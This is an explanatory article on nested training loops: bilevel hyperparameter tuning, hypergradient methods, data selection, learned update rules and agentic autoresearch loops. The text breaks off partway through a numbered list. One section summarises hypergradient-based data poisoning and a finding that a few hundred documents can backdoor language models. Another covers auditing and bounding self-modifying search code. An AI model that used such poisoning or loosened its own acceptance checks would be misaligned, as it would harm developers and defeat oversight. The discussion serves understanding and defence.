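# Nested training loops: how machine learning systems tune their own training, and whether the process can be audited and bounded

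## What does it mean for a learner to tune its own training pipeline?

In a nested training loop, an inner loop trains a model, and an outer loop adjusts the settings for that training in response to a score. The score is usually the trained model's error on data not used in the inner loop's training. Training a model several times with different settings and keeping the best result is a manual version of this process.

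The most familiar case is choosing a regularisation strength. Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the training error, so that the model fits less of the noise in its examples. Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues (2018), in *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning*, use ridge regression as their example. A linear model predicts a number y from inputs x using a vector of weights w. Training finds the w that minimises the squared error plus λ‖w‖², where λ is the regularisation strength. The outer loop trains one model with each of several values of λ and keeps the value whose model has the lowest error on the validation data, a set of examples used only to compare candidates.

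In a toy example, the training data is a single point with x = 1 and y = 3, and the validation data is a single point with x = 1 and y = 2. Training minimises (3 − w)² + λw², which gives w = 3/(1 + λ). The validation error is then (2 − 3/(1 + λ))². This is 1 with no penalty (λ = 0) and falls to 0 at λ = 0.5, so the outer loop returns λ = 0.5 and a model with w = 2.

### The general form

Mathematicians call this a bilevel optimisation problem. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a general form which, with the letters changed slightly, reads:

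minimise F(λ, θ*(λ)) over λ in Λ, where θ*(λ) minimises G(λ, θ) over θ.

θ stands for everything that training adjusts, such as the weights of a neural network. The meta-parameters λ are everything that the outer loop sets, and Λ is the range of values it can choose from. The word "hyperparameter" usually means the ordinary numerical and categorical settings in λ. G is the training loss, including any penalty. θ*(λ) is the parameters that training reaches under the settings λ, and F is the loss of that trained model on the validation data. In the ridge example, λ affects the validation error only by changing which model training produces.

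The inner loop takes λ as fixed and cannot change it during training, as Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*. The outer loop has to run the inner loop to evaluate any λ, which is why the problem takes so much computation. In *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) give the example of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, which has to train for more than two hours on one rented cloud machine to produce a single value of F.

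The form is also ambiguous when training has several equally good solutions that score differently on the validation data. In an example from Salas (2025), *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, the outer level minimises |x| + y, while the inner level picks y between 0 and 1 to minimise −xy. At x = 0 every y is equally good for the inner level, so the outer objective could be anything from 0 to 1. Theorists resolve this by assuming either the inner solution that is best for the outer level (the optimistic convention) or the one that is worst (the pessimistic convention). Actual training follows neither convention. Gradient descent ends at some minimiser, which need not be the one with the best validation loss, as Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues note. For a neural network, then, F depends on the optimiser and the random seed as well as on λ.

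### Why the two levels use different data

Minimising the training loss over λ and θ together makes the penalty as weak as the allowed range permits, at any scale. In the toy example this gives λ = 0 and w = 3, with a loss of exactly zero. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues discuss a text classifier whose regularisation strength may lie anywhere between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵, and joint minimisation would return 10⁻⁵ whatever the training data were. Keeping two levels but scoring both on the training data also gives λ = 0 in the toy example. The penalty exists to make the model fit its training data less closely, so we need other data to judge whether it is worth having.

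The validation data cannot give a fair estimate of how good the final model is. The toy model has a validation error of zero because the outer loop fitted λ to that one validation example. On a fresh example with x = 1 and y = 2.4, its error is 0.16. The final check therefore needs a third set, the holdout, which neither loop uses. *Second-Order Bilevel Optimization with Accelerated Convergence Rates* (2026) has a typical split for a tuning experiment: 5,657 examples for training, 5,657 for validation and 7,532 for the final test. When data are scarce, practitioners often use cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the validation set and the scores are averaged. This makes the score less noisy but requires more training runs. A holdout is still necessary because the outer loop adapts λ to the averaged score.

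Data that the outer level uses to score its choices are validation data, even if they are called test data. For example, *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) mentions "test accuracy" as a quantity that the outer level might maximise.

### What the outer loop can set

Engstrom and colleagues apply the word "metaparameters" to the whole training set-up, including the choice of data, the architecture and the initial weights. On their view even a grid search, which tries every combination from a short list of values, is an optimisation algorithm over that space, though a crude one. The possibilities run roughly from little control over the pipeline to a great deal:

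- A few ordinary hyperparameters, such as the regularisation strength or the batch size.
- A learning-rate schedule, which fixes how far the weights move at each training step. This can mean a separate number for every step.
- Weights on the training examples. A pool of n examples contains 2ⁿ possible training sets, far too many to try, so researchers let each example count for more or less and adjust those weights continuously.
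- Augmentation, meaning the alterations (crops, rotations, added noise) that training applies to its examples.
- The architecture. One common method, which Dong describes, blends several candidate operations at each point in the network and tunes the proportions. Afterwards it keeps the strongest candidate at each point. The resulting network is not quite the one that the search scored, so it needs retraining and a fresh evaluation.
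- The starting weights, the training loss or the update rule itself. A small neural network can take the place of the gradient descent formula, and the outer loop then trains that network.
- The training code. In autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a language model edits a file called train.py, runs it and keeps the edit if the validation score improves.
- The search procedure, meaning the code that decides which change to try next and whether to keep it.

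The number of quantities a learner tunes matters less than which parts of the pipeline they affect. A learner can tune a million data weights without changing its optimiser or architecture, but it can replace either by editing one line of code.

*Bilevel Autoresearch* (Qu and Lu, 2026) adds two levels of control above Karpathy's loop. The lower level adjusts search parameters. For example, it can freeze a setting after three proposals to change it have brought no improvement. The higher level writes new Python code for the search program and inserts it while the search is running, so it can also change the rule for accepting a change, which the lower level cannot. "Inner" and "outer" are therefore relative terms, since Karpathy's loop is the outer loop around a training run but the inner loop of Qu and Lu's system.

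Dong describes scientific discovery systems that go further, with an outer loop that revises the criterion the inner search uses to judge its candidates. A better score may then mean only that the criterion became easier, unless some external evaluation stays fixed.

### Who does the tuning, and how exactly

In most of these cases a separate optimiser tunes the learner, so the learner does not literally tune itself. For example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had no part in choosing its settings. Its developers used Bayesian optimisation, a method that predicts from past trials which settings to try next. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues report that this raised the program's win rate in self-play games from 50% to 66.5%. "Self-tuning" fairly describes only the learner and optimiser together, where no person picks λ between runs.

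Qu and Lu's system comes closer because the same language model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, runs every level of the search. But the model being trained is a different, much smaller one. The DeepSeek model rewrites the program that directs its own search, while its weights never change. The strictest version of self-tuning dates to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced what Hospedales and colleagues call self-referential learning, in which a neural network receives its own weights as input and predicts updates to them.

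These systems also don't solve the bilevel problem exactly. Training a neural network almost never reaches θ*(λ), so in practice the outer loop scores the model after some number of steps T. Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues prove that the best settings for this shortened problem approach the best settings for the original as T grows, provided that the training loss has a single minimum for every λ and some continuity conditions hold. They also regard the shortened problem as legitimate in its own right. Tuning a learning rate depends on the shortened problem, because if training always ran to a unique minimum, the learning rate would have no effect on the result.

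Loops that write code fit the bilevel framework less closely. In autoresearch, every run stops after five minutes of computing, which allows about 12 experiments an hour, according to the blog techntrek (2026). Qu and Lu allow 30 such runs per search. Their λ is a program, so there is no derivative to follow, and they call the result a "finite-budget, non-differentiable analogue" of the classical problem. Theorems about bilevel optimisation do not automatically apply to it. The loop finds code that does well after five minutes on a particular machine, and that code may not do best after a day.

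### A short history

The mathematics began in economics. In 1838 Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed two firms that sell the same good and choose their output simultaneously. In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg let one firm, the leader, move first, knowing how the other, the follower, would respond. If price falls linearly as total output rises, the leader produces 50% more than it would in Cournot's model and its profit is 12.5% higher. Salas derives both results. In the notation above, λ is the leader's output and θ*(λ) is the follower's best response. Stackelberg's leader has a formula for that response, but a machine learning outer loop has to train a model to find it.

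A second root is operations research, where mathematicians studied optimisation problems that contain another optimisation problem as a constraint. *A Review on Bilevel Optimization* (Sinha, Malo and Deb, 2017) traces both lines. The applications were mostly in policy and planning. For example, a government might set an incentive for using less fertiliser, knowing that farmers will adjust their plans to maximise profit. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) lists other uses, including border security, pricing and, more recently, choosing hyperparameters and neural architectures.

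Hyperparameter search developed largely apart from this work. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues trace some of its methods to a 1951 technique of Box and Wilson for designing experiments. Gradient-based tuning appeared in 2000, and in 2008 Kunapuli and colleagues treated the choice of hyperparameters by cross-validation as a bilevel problem. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, had its own literature from 1987 onwards. Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues put the two fields into one framework in 2018 and identified the main difference between them. Hyperparameter search usually produces a trained model for one task, while meta-learning averages over many tasks to produce λ itself, for use on future tasks. Research agents, which are language models that propose and run machine learning experiments, are the most recent development. Qu and Lu posted the first version of their paper in March 2026.

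### Three meanings of "bounded", and what an audit needs

People who call such a loop bounded may mean different things. One meaning is that the optimisation error is bounded, so the outer search provably gets close to the best settings, or at least to a point where small changes in λ no longer help. *Natural Hypergradient Descent* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves the weaker kind of result. With high probability, its algorithm reaches a point where the hypergradient, the slope of the validation loss with respect to λ, is nearly zero. The proof assumes that the training loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped with a single minimum), which is true of ridge regression with a positive penalty but generally not of deep networks.

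Bounding the optimisation error does not bound the gap between the validation score and true performance. In the toy example the optimisation error is zero, since λ = 0.5 is exactly optimal, yet the model does worse on the fresh example than on the validation example. Theory about this gap is less settled. *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) concludes that existing theories still cannot soundly explain overfitting to the validation set. *Fine-grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) assumes in its experiments that validation and test examples come from the same distribution, but a model in use may well receive data from a different one.

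Finally, "bounded" can mean a limit on what the loop may change or spend. People impose this limit rather than prove it mathematically. Karpathy's agent may edit train.py but not the code that loads the data or computes the score, and Qu and Lu also lock two settings that control network size. A loop can obey all such rules and still return poor settings with a score that overstates how good they are.

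An audit would have to check each of these claims separately, and a finished model with its validation score is not enough evidence for any of them. For a claim about optimisation, the auditor needs to know which problem the search solved and whether the proof's assumptions hold for that problem. For a claim about performance, the auditor needs to know which data influenced the search, how many candidates it scored, and whether the holdout went unused until the end. For a claim about limits, the auditor needs a record of what the loop changed and what resources it used. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues ask researchers to publish the search algorithm, its budget and the search space, and observe that published papers often omit even the hyperparameters.

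That request suits a search over a fixed list of settings. When the outer loop writes code, it can make any change that Python can express in the files open to it, so the auditor has to examine the changes themselves. Qu and Lu's system tests each new piece of search code by importing it, and restores the old version if the import fails. The test caught one module out of six, which needed a library that wasn't installed. A module that imported without error but loosened the rule for accepting changes would have passed.

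## How can a gradient be taken through a whole training run?

A training run is a long chain of arithmetic. Each step computes a gradient on some examples and adjusts the model's weights slightly. Almost every operation has a derivative, so the chain rule applies to the whole run. It gives the slope of the validation loss with respect to anything that went into the calculation, such as a penalty strength, the learning rate at step 500 or the weight on a single training example. This slope is called the hypergradient, or in some papers the metagradient. For a million example weights, one hypergradient has a million entries, which show whether to raise or lower each weight. A grid search could not cover that many.

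Researchers compute this gradient in two main ways. Unrolling differentiates back through the training steps one at a time. Implicit differentiation uses only the fact that training ended at a minimum of the training loss.

### A worked example

A model with a single weight θ is enough to compare them. Let the training loss be G = ½(θ − 2)² + ½λθ² and the validation loss be F = ½(θ − 1)². The training data pull θ towards 2, the penalty pulls it towards 0, and the validation loss is lowest at θ = 1. Setting the derivative of G to zero gives θ* = 2/(1 + λ), so the best λ is 1. Suppose the outer loop starts at λ = 0, where full training would end at θ* = 2.

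We can compute the exact hypergradient because this problem has a formula for θ*. At θ = 2, the slope of the validation loss is θ − 1 = 1. The trained weight changes with λ at the rate −2/(1 + λ)², which is −2 at λ = 0. The hypergradient is the product of these two values, −2. Because it is negative, gradient descent increases λ, which lowers the validation loss.

A neural network has no formula for θ*, only the training steps. Take gradient descent from θ₀ = 0 with a step size α of 0.5. At λ = 0 the weight goes from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. Write sₖ for the derivative of θₖ with respect to λ. Differentiating the update rule gives

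sₖ₊₁ = (1 − α(1 + λ))sₖ − αθₖ.

The first term carries forward λ's influence on earlier steps, which halves at every step here. The second is the penalty's direct effect on the current step. Starting from s₀ = 0, the next three values are 0, −0.5 and −1. Multiplying each by θₖ − 1, the slope of the validation loss, gives hypergradients of 0, −0.25 and −0.75 after one, two and three steps. Ten steps give −1.97. Short runs underestimate the hypergradient badly because the penalty has had little time to act, and it has no effect on the first step because the weight is zero.

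### Forwards or backwards

The recursion above, called forward-mode differentiation, runs alongside training and needs no record of past weights. However, every meta-parameter needs its own s, and each s has as many entries as the model has weights. The method therefore works well for two or three hyperparameters but is impractical for a million data weights.

Reverse mode starts from the end. In the three-step run it begins with 0.75, the slope of the validation loss at θ₃. The last update started from θ₂ = 1.5, so it contributes 0.75 × (−0.5 × 1.5) = −0.5625. Going back through that update halves the slope to 0.375. The second update started from θ₁ = 1 and contributes −0.1875, and the first contributes nothing. The total is −0.75, as before. For many weights, *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* gives the same calculation for K steps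 as

∇f = ∇_λF − α Σₖ ∇²_λθG(θₖ) · [Πⱼ (I − α∇²_θθG(θⱼ))] · ∇_θF(θ_K),

where k runs from 0 to K − 1 and j from k + 1 to K − 1. The mixed derivative ∇²_λθG measures how λ changes the gradient at step k. The product in square brackets carries that change through the remaining steps. Each of its factors contains the Hessian ∇²_θθG, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves.

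One backward pass computes the gradient for all the meta-parameters. But it uses the weights in reverse order, θ₂ before θ₁ before θ₀, so the computer has to store them or compute them again. Engstrom and colleagues note that plain automatic differentiation, which records every intermediate result, would need to store terabytes of data even for a toy network that classifies handwritten digits.

### Using only the end of training

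Implicit differentiation needs no record of the training run. For every λ, the gradient of the training loss G with respect to θ is zero at the minimum θ*. Differentiating this condition with respect to λ gives H · dθ*/dλ + C = 0, where H is the Hessian of G at θ* and C is the mixed derivative of G with respect to θ and λ. Hence dθ*/dλ = −H⁻¹C, and the hypergradient is −Cᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_θF, plus a direct term if λ also appears in the validation loss F. In the example, H = 1, C = θ* = 2 and ∇_θF = 1, so the hypergradient is exactly −2.

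Memory no longer grows with the length of training. The difficulty is H⁻¹. A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, which nobody can store, let alone invert. Practical methods use only the product of H with a vector, which automatic differentiation supplies for a few times the cost of an ordinary gradient. The conjugate gradient method treats Hx = ∇_θF as a system of linear equations and improves a guess for x with one such product per round. A Neumann series instead writes the inverse as a sum,

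H⁻¹ = α[I + (I − αH) + (I − αH)² + …],

and cuts it off after a few terms. The sum converges if every eigenvalue of αH lies between 0 and 2. With α = 0.5, keeping one, two and three terms gives hypergradients of −1, −1.5 and −1.75.

Both methods start only after training has finished. Kong and colleagues instead build up an estimate of the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, during training, on a second device. They replace the Hessian with the Fisher matrix, an average of products of gradients that training already computes. For models trained by maximum likelihood, the two matrices are equal at the minimum. Each new gradient changes the Fisher matrix simply enough that a standard formula can update its inverse directly.

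The Neumann results turn out to be a form of unrolling as well. Suppose training has already settled at θ = 2 and we differentiate only through its last K steps. The answers are again −1, −1.5 and −1.75. So for a given number of steps, it matters a good deal which part of the run they come from:

| Steps or terms | Unrolled from θ₀ = 0 | Last steps of a converged run (same as Neumann) |
|---|---|---|
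| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.25 | −1.5 |
| 3 | −0.75 | −1.75 |
| 10 | −1.97 | −1.998 |
| Exact value | −2 | −2 |

The implicit formula is also inexact when training stops early. At θ₃ = 1.75 it gives −0.75 × 1.75, or about −1.31. That is closer to −2 than the unrolled answer of −0.75, but −0.75 is the actual derivative of the three-step run. Which number to use depends on whether the outer loop is tuning a short run or using it as a stand-in for a long one. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the implicit estimate is no longer guaranteed to be correct for large neural networks, whose losses have many minima.

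The implicit formula also can't tune settings that affect only the path of training, such as the learning rate α or the order of the data, because they don't appear in G. Unrolling can handle the learning rate. After two steps in the example, it gives a derivative of the validation loss with respect to α of 1, so a smaller step size would help. It would leave θ nearer to 1, much as stopping early would.

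### The trouble with short horizons

Unrolling thousands of steps takes a lot of computation, so researchers often unroll a few and hope that the result carries over to the full run. In the example, this does little harm when the step size is 0.5. The hypergradient is too small, but λ = 1 is still a best choice at every horizon. With a step size of 0.25, the weight reaches only 0.875 after two steps, and the two-step hypergradient at λ = 0 is about +0.016, which has the wrong sign. The weight hasn't yet passed 1, so a penalty only slows its approach, and the outer loop would lower the penalty even though full training requires a higher one.

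*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) showed how severe this can be for learning rates. The paper first compared the best short-run and long-run schedules on a toy problem, a quadratic loss with noise, and then reported experiments on standard datasets. Even with a horizon of 100 steps, the outer loop chose learning rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude. A lower rate reduces the loss immediately because the weights jitter less, but it also slows progress over the rest of training, which a short horizon doesn't take into account.

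Fixing this requires a longer horizon, because with more computing power the outer loop would only find the best setting for the short training run more accurately. The obstacle to a longer horizon is memory.

### REPLAY

REPLAY, an algorithm by Engstrom and colleagues, computes the exact hypergradient of a complete training run. It works because any past state of training can be recomputed from an earlier one. Storing every second state, for instance, halves the memory needed but requires running half the steps again.

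REPLAY applies this idea repeatedly. For example, it can split a run of 1,000 steps into ten segments of 100 and, on the first pass, save only the state at the start of each segment. It then reruns the last segment, saving every tenth state. Next, it reruns the last ten steps, holds all ten states in memory and differentiates backwards through them. It then deletes those ten states and moves to the ten steps before. At any moment it holds about 30 states instead of 1,000.

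In general, with k segments at each level and T training steps, the algorithm stores on the order of k·log_k(T) states and runs training 1 + log_k(T) times, which is four in this case. A larger k requires more storage but fewer repeats. A two-billion-weight model trained with Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every weight, has a state of about 24 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Storing a thousand of these states would take 24 terabytes, while storing thirty takes 720 gigabytes.

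An older method stores no states and recovers them by running the optimiser in reverse. Engstrom and colleagues decided against it because even plain stochastic gradient descent can't be run in reverse, and rounding errors build up in optimisers that can.

REPLAY works only if the repeated steps match the originals, so training has to be deterministic. The order of the data, the random augmentations and every other source of randomness must be the same. If a repeat in the worked example reached θ₂ = 1.4 instead of the original 1.5, the backward pass would combine derivatives from two different runs. Determinism also helps auditors, because anyone with the code, data, seeds and suitable hardware can reproduce the run.

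The method still needs much more computing power than ordinary training. Differentiating through a backward pass takes two to three times as many operations as the backward pass itself. Engstrom and colleagues' code also needs higher numerical precision than is usual for training large models. The specialised software that speeds up normal training did not support this kind of differentiation at the time.

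### Why exact gradients can be useless

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training code, many of the hypergradients were plus or minus infinity, and the others generally did not help in choosing better settings.

The product in the unrolled formula shows one way this can happen. In the worked example every factor is 0.5, so the influence of early steps fades. If the curvature were 6 instead of 1, the factor would be 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2, and the influence would double in size with each step. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic overflows after about 128 doublings. A neural network can pass through sharply curved regions without its training failing, but the derivative still includes the large factors from those regions. *Learnable Loss Geometries with Mirror Descent for Scalable and Convergent Meta-Learning* (2025) proves a bound on how fast the hypergradient can change as the meta-parameters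 move, and the bound grows exponentially with the number of inner steps. The bound covers the worst case, and real runs may behave far better.

A hypergradient can be useless even when it is finite. It gives the slope of the validation loss at one exact setting. If the loss is jagged, the slope may be quite different a tiny distance away, so a step based on it may not reduce the loss.

Engstrom and colleagues call a training procedure "metasmooth" if small changes to its settings have steady, predictable effects, and they propose a test for this that takes little compute. The test involves training three models, one with the original settings, one with a small change and one with twice that change. It then checks whether the first and second halves of the change moved each weight in the same direction. The score is the average agreement over all weights, with those that moved most counting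 more heavily, and it runs from −1 to 1. In the worked example, λ = 0, 0.1 and 0.2 give trained weights of 2, 1.82 and 1.67. Both moves are downward, so the score is 1.

They tried the test on ResNet-9, a small image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The meta-parameters were the pixels of 1,000 training images. Standard training scored poorly. The score improved with wider layers, with normalisation before each nonlinear operation instead of after it, and with a scaled-down final output. The smoothest versions lost only a little accuracy. The score also predicted well how far hypergradients could move the validation loss. That is better evidence for the score than its definition alone, because the test checks only one random direction from one starting point.

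The outer loop is therefore often tuning a modified pipeline, and its choices may not work in the original one. Engstrom and colleagues checked whether they do directly in only one of the cases below.

### Choosing data and schedules

Engstrom and colleagues got their largest gains from choosing training data. In the DataComp competition, entrants choose examples from a large pool of captioned web images, while the training code stays the same. The resulting model, which learns to match pictures with text, is scored on 38 tests. Engstrom and colleagues put a tiny extra weight on every example at one training step and compute the hypergradient with respect to those weights. If increasing an example's weight would lower the loss, they add a copy of the example, and otherwise they remove one. They make these changes for a random fraction of the pool, then retrain and repeat.

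On the small version of the competition, this approach beat the previous best entry by about as much as that entry had beaten randomly chosen data. Examples from the same tasks as the tests, but not from the test sets themselves, guided the search. The result is therefore good evidence that hypergradients can fit a training set to known tasks, but weaker evidence about tasks that nobody had in mind when choosing the data.

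Engstrom and colleagues used the same method to choose instruction-tuning data (examples of questions and good answers) for Google's Gemma-2B language model. Accuracy on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, rose from 35.2% with all the data to 36.7% with the selected data. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, it rose from 41.2% to 42.5%. An earlier selection method called LESS scored 35.2% on BBH and 41.8% on MMLU. The gains are modest, and the researchers saw signs of overfitting, which is expected when a search adjusts 270,679 counts to suit a handful of target examples.

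Starting from a constant learning rate, 50 hypergradient steps found a schedule that gave about the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the best of more than 1,000 schedules in a grid search. Comparing 50 steps with 1,000 trials somewhat overstates the gradient method's advantage, because each step requires several training runs and has to wait for the one before, while a grid search can run all its trials at once. Engstrom and colleagues advise against using hypergradients to tune a few well-studied hyperparameters. But the experiment shows that REPLAY can tune learning-rate schedules, which implicit differentiation cannot.

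### Turning the gradient around

An outer loop that raises the validation loss instead of lowering it makes the model worse. Engstrom and colleagues used this to poison training data. Their hypothetical attacker could alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%) but could not see the test images. The attacker repeatedly trains a model, computes the hypergradient with respect to the altered images and their labels, and changes them to raise the loss.

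Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The strongest earlier attack, under the same restrictions, reduced it by less than one percentage point. For comparison, a single-layer network reaches 83% on clean data.

Engstrom and colleagues designed the attack against a metasmooth version of the training code, but a real attacker can't choose the victim's code. So they put the same poisoned images into a standard training run, where accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. The attack was weaker there but still clearly worked. It still assumes that the attacker has the training set and a close copy of the training procedure. An outer loop has both by design, but most outsiders would not.

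The result matters for anyone hoping to bound a loop by limiting its edit scope, the part of the pipeline it may change, because permission to alter 2.5% of the data was enough to lower accuracy by 14 points. Small shares of data can matter in language models too. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. The attack didn't use hypergradients, and a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, is a different harm from a general loss of accuracy. But in both cases the percentage of data that someone may edit is a poor measure of the damage they can do.

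### Scaling up with short windows

Google DeepMind has taken another approach to scale, unrolling only a few steps at a time, reducing the memory those steps need and repeating the calculation throughout training. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, MixFlow-MG. Standard software computes Hessian-vector products by applying reverse mode twice, which requires storing the intermediate results of the inner backward pass. Because the Hessian is symmetric, MixFlow-MG can compute the same products by applying forward mode on top of reverse mode, without storing those results.

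In tests with language models, MixFlow-MG cut temporary working memory by about 75% in most configurations and by more than 90% in the best ones. Time per outer step fell by up to 25%. The stored weights and optimiser states still take up more memory with every step in the window, and the main comparisons used windows of two to eight steps. MixFlow-MG therefore makes larger models practical, but the horizon is still short.

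*DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, uses it to filter the text that language models train on. A 50-million-parameter network, the rater, learns to score every piece of text. In the outer loop, eight language models of 400 million parameters learn from batches in which higher-scoring text counts for more. After every two training steps, the system measures the loss on withheld text and adjusts the rater using the hypergradient through those two steps. Unlike Engstrom and colleagues' method, which has one number for each example in a given pool, DataRater produces a function that can also score new text.

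The trained rater discards the lowest-scoring text. An ordinary search over five proportions with a small model determined how much to discard. The best choice was to discard 75% of the Pile (lightly filtered), 50% of a less-filtered version of the web collection C4, and 10% of C4 itself (already heavily filtered). A model with a billion parameters trained on the remaining text then matched the results of training on the full collection with up to 46.6% less computation. The gains were largest on the lower-quality collections and slight on C4. Results improved in 73 of 84 comparisons across model sizes, datasets and measures.

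The 46.6% excludes the computation used to train the rater, which is about 58.4% of what it takes to train one billion-parameter model. Using the rater therefore increases total computation for someone who trains a single model of that size, but can reduce it for someone who trains two or more on the same data, or a much larger one.

Two steps is a very short window, given what Wu and colleagues found. Calian and colleagues tried windows of one, two, four and eight steps and found that two did about as well as the longer ones. This is only partly reassuring, because a bias that appears over thousands of steps would affect all four windows in much the same way. Better evidence is that models trained from scratch on the filtered text for a full run did improve. A short window may also bias data weights less than learning rates, because garbled text is unhelpful both early and late in training.

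The low-scoring examples give some idea of what the rater learned. They include scanning errors, wrongly encoded characters, long runs of white space and private security keys, but also text in languages other than English. More than 97% of the Pile is English, and the outer loop rewarded faster learning on text from the same collection. A developer who wanted a multilingual model would need different validation data.

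### Learning the update rule

The meta-parameters can also be the learning algorithm itself. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. People normally write the rule for that adjustment by hand. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) describes an early alternative, which uses a gradient through several of an agent's updates to change its training objective as it trains. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) instead describes a method that learns one rule from training many agents, so that the rule could work for agents with different internal designs.

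In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) took the second approach much further. Their rule, DiscoRL, is a neural network that starts with random weights. It receives an agent's predictions and rewards and produces the loss that the agent trains on. Some of those predictions have no preset meaning, so the outer loop can find uses for them. Hundreds of agents train in parallel with the same rule, each in its own environment, and a hypergradient through their updates adjusts the rule to improve their performance. The agents, environments and outer loop are all deterministic, as in REPLAY, partly so that training can resume exactly after a hardware failure.

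The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. The researchers then tested it without further adjustment on two unfamiliar collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. A second version, Disco103, learned from all three, and the researchers tested both versions on three more environments, including the dungeon game NetHack. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or roughly matched the best existing algorithms on a number of benchmarks, and that it improved with more, and more varied, training environments. It also worked for agents much larger than those it had learned from. This transfer is the strongest evidence that the outer loop found a rule that is not specific to Atari. The rule is harder to inspect than a handwritten one because it consists of network weights instead of a few equations. The researchers have published the weights of Disco103 and the code that trained it, so others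 can at least test it in environments they choose.

### Deciding what data to collect

In all these systems, the data or the environments already exist. *GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses hypergradients to decide what data people should collect next. Robots often learn by copying demonstrations that a person performs by remote control, and every demonstration takes time. GUILD trains a control policy on the demonstrations collected so far, then computes how giving each one slightly more weight would change the loss on a small dataset from the place where the robot will work. It averages these effects over each task, and people record more demonstrations of the task that lowers this loss most. GUILD then repeats the calculation, because the tenth demonstration of a task is usually worth less than the first.

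In simulation and on real robots, this produced better policies than several other collection strategies, including the choices of experienced roboticists. Scoring the tasks takes one training run per round, whereas the closest earlier method trains several policies for each factor it considers. But the gradient can only rank tasks that people have already demonstrated, because there is no derivative with respect to, for example, a kitchen layout nobody has tried. GUILD therefore uses a vision-language model, which works with both images and text, to suggest new tasks based on the rankings so far.

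## How are pipelines tuned when no gradient is available?

Many changes to a training pipeline have no derivative. A network has eight layers or nine, a line of code is either in the script or not, and some settings crash the run because the model doesn't fit in the graphics card's memory. The outer loop can still run the pipeline and measure the score. Researchers call a search that relies only on these scores black-box optimisation.

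*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure. The search keeps a history of the settings it has tried and their scores. In each round, it uses this history to choose a new setting, runs it and records the result, until it has used up its budget of trials. Methods differ in how they choose the next setting.

### Choosing the next trial

Random search draws each trial's settings independently from ranges that a person sets in advance. Because no trial depends on earlier scores, all of them can run at once. Random search can also test more values of an important setting than a grid with the same number of trials. If only one of two settings matters, nine trials on a three-by-three grid test just three values of that setting, while nine random trials test nine.

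Bayesian optimisation uses earlier scores to fit a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the loss at untried settings. The usual surrogate, a Gaussian process, also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. An acquisition function combines the prediction and uncertainty into one value per setting, and the search runs the setting with the best value. A simple version subtracts twice the uncertainty from the predicted loss and picks the lowest result. Suppose setting A has a predicted loss of 0.980 with an uncertainty of 0.002, and setting B has a predicted loss of 0.985 with an uncertainty of 0.010. Their values are 0.976 and 0.965, so the search tries B. Although A has the lower predicted loss, B could turn out to be much better. The search then updates the surrogate with the new score and repeats the process.

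A popular variant is the tree-structured Parzen estimator, or TPE. It divides past trials into good ones and the rest, estimates how the settings in each group are distributed, and proposes settings that are common in the good group and rare in the other. CMA-ES belongs to a different family, evolutionary methods. It draws trials from a bell-shaped distribution around its current best guess, then shifts and reshapes the distribution to favour the settings that scored well.

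Population-based training changes the settings during training. A group of models trains in parallel, each with its own settings. At regular intervals, the method replaces the weights and settings of the weakest models with those of the strongest, then changes the copied settings slightly at random. This produces a trained model and a schedule of settings. Because a model has to do well at the next interval to avoid being replaced, the method can favour settings that improve performance quickly, much like the short-horizon bias that Wu and colleagues found in gradient-based tuning.

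All these methods use the settings' values without using any knowledge of what the settings mean, so TPE would behave the same way if someone renamed the learning rate "setting 7". They also need a person to list the settings and their ranges. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard Bayesian optimisation fixes its whole strategy before the first trial. A language model, by contrast, has learned a good deal about learning rates from its training text, and it can propose a change that nobody listed.

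### Karpathy's autoresearch

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, published a very small system built on this idea. The agent edits only train.py, which contains the model, the optimiser and the training loop. A second file, prepare.py, loads the data and computes the score. A third, program.md, holds instructions in plain English, which a person writes. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The agent reads the instructions, the current train.py and the results so far.
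2. It edits train.py. It might change a learning rate, or it might rewrite part of the network.
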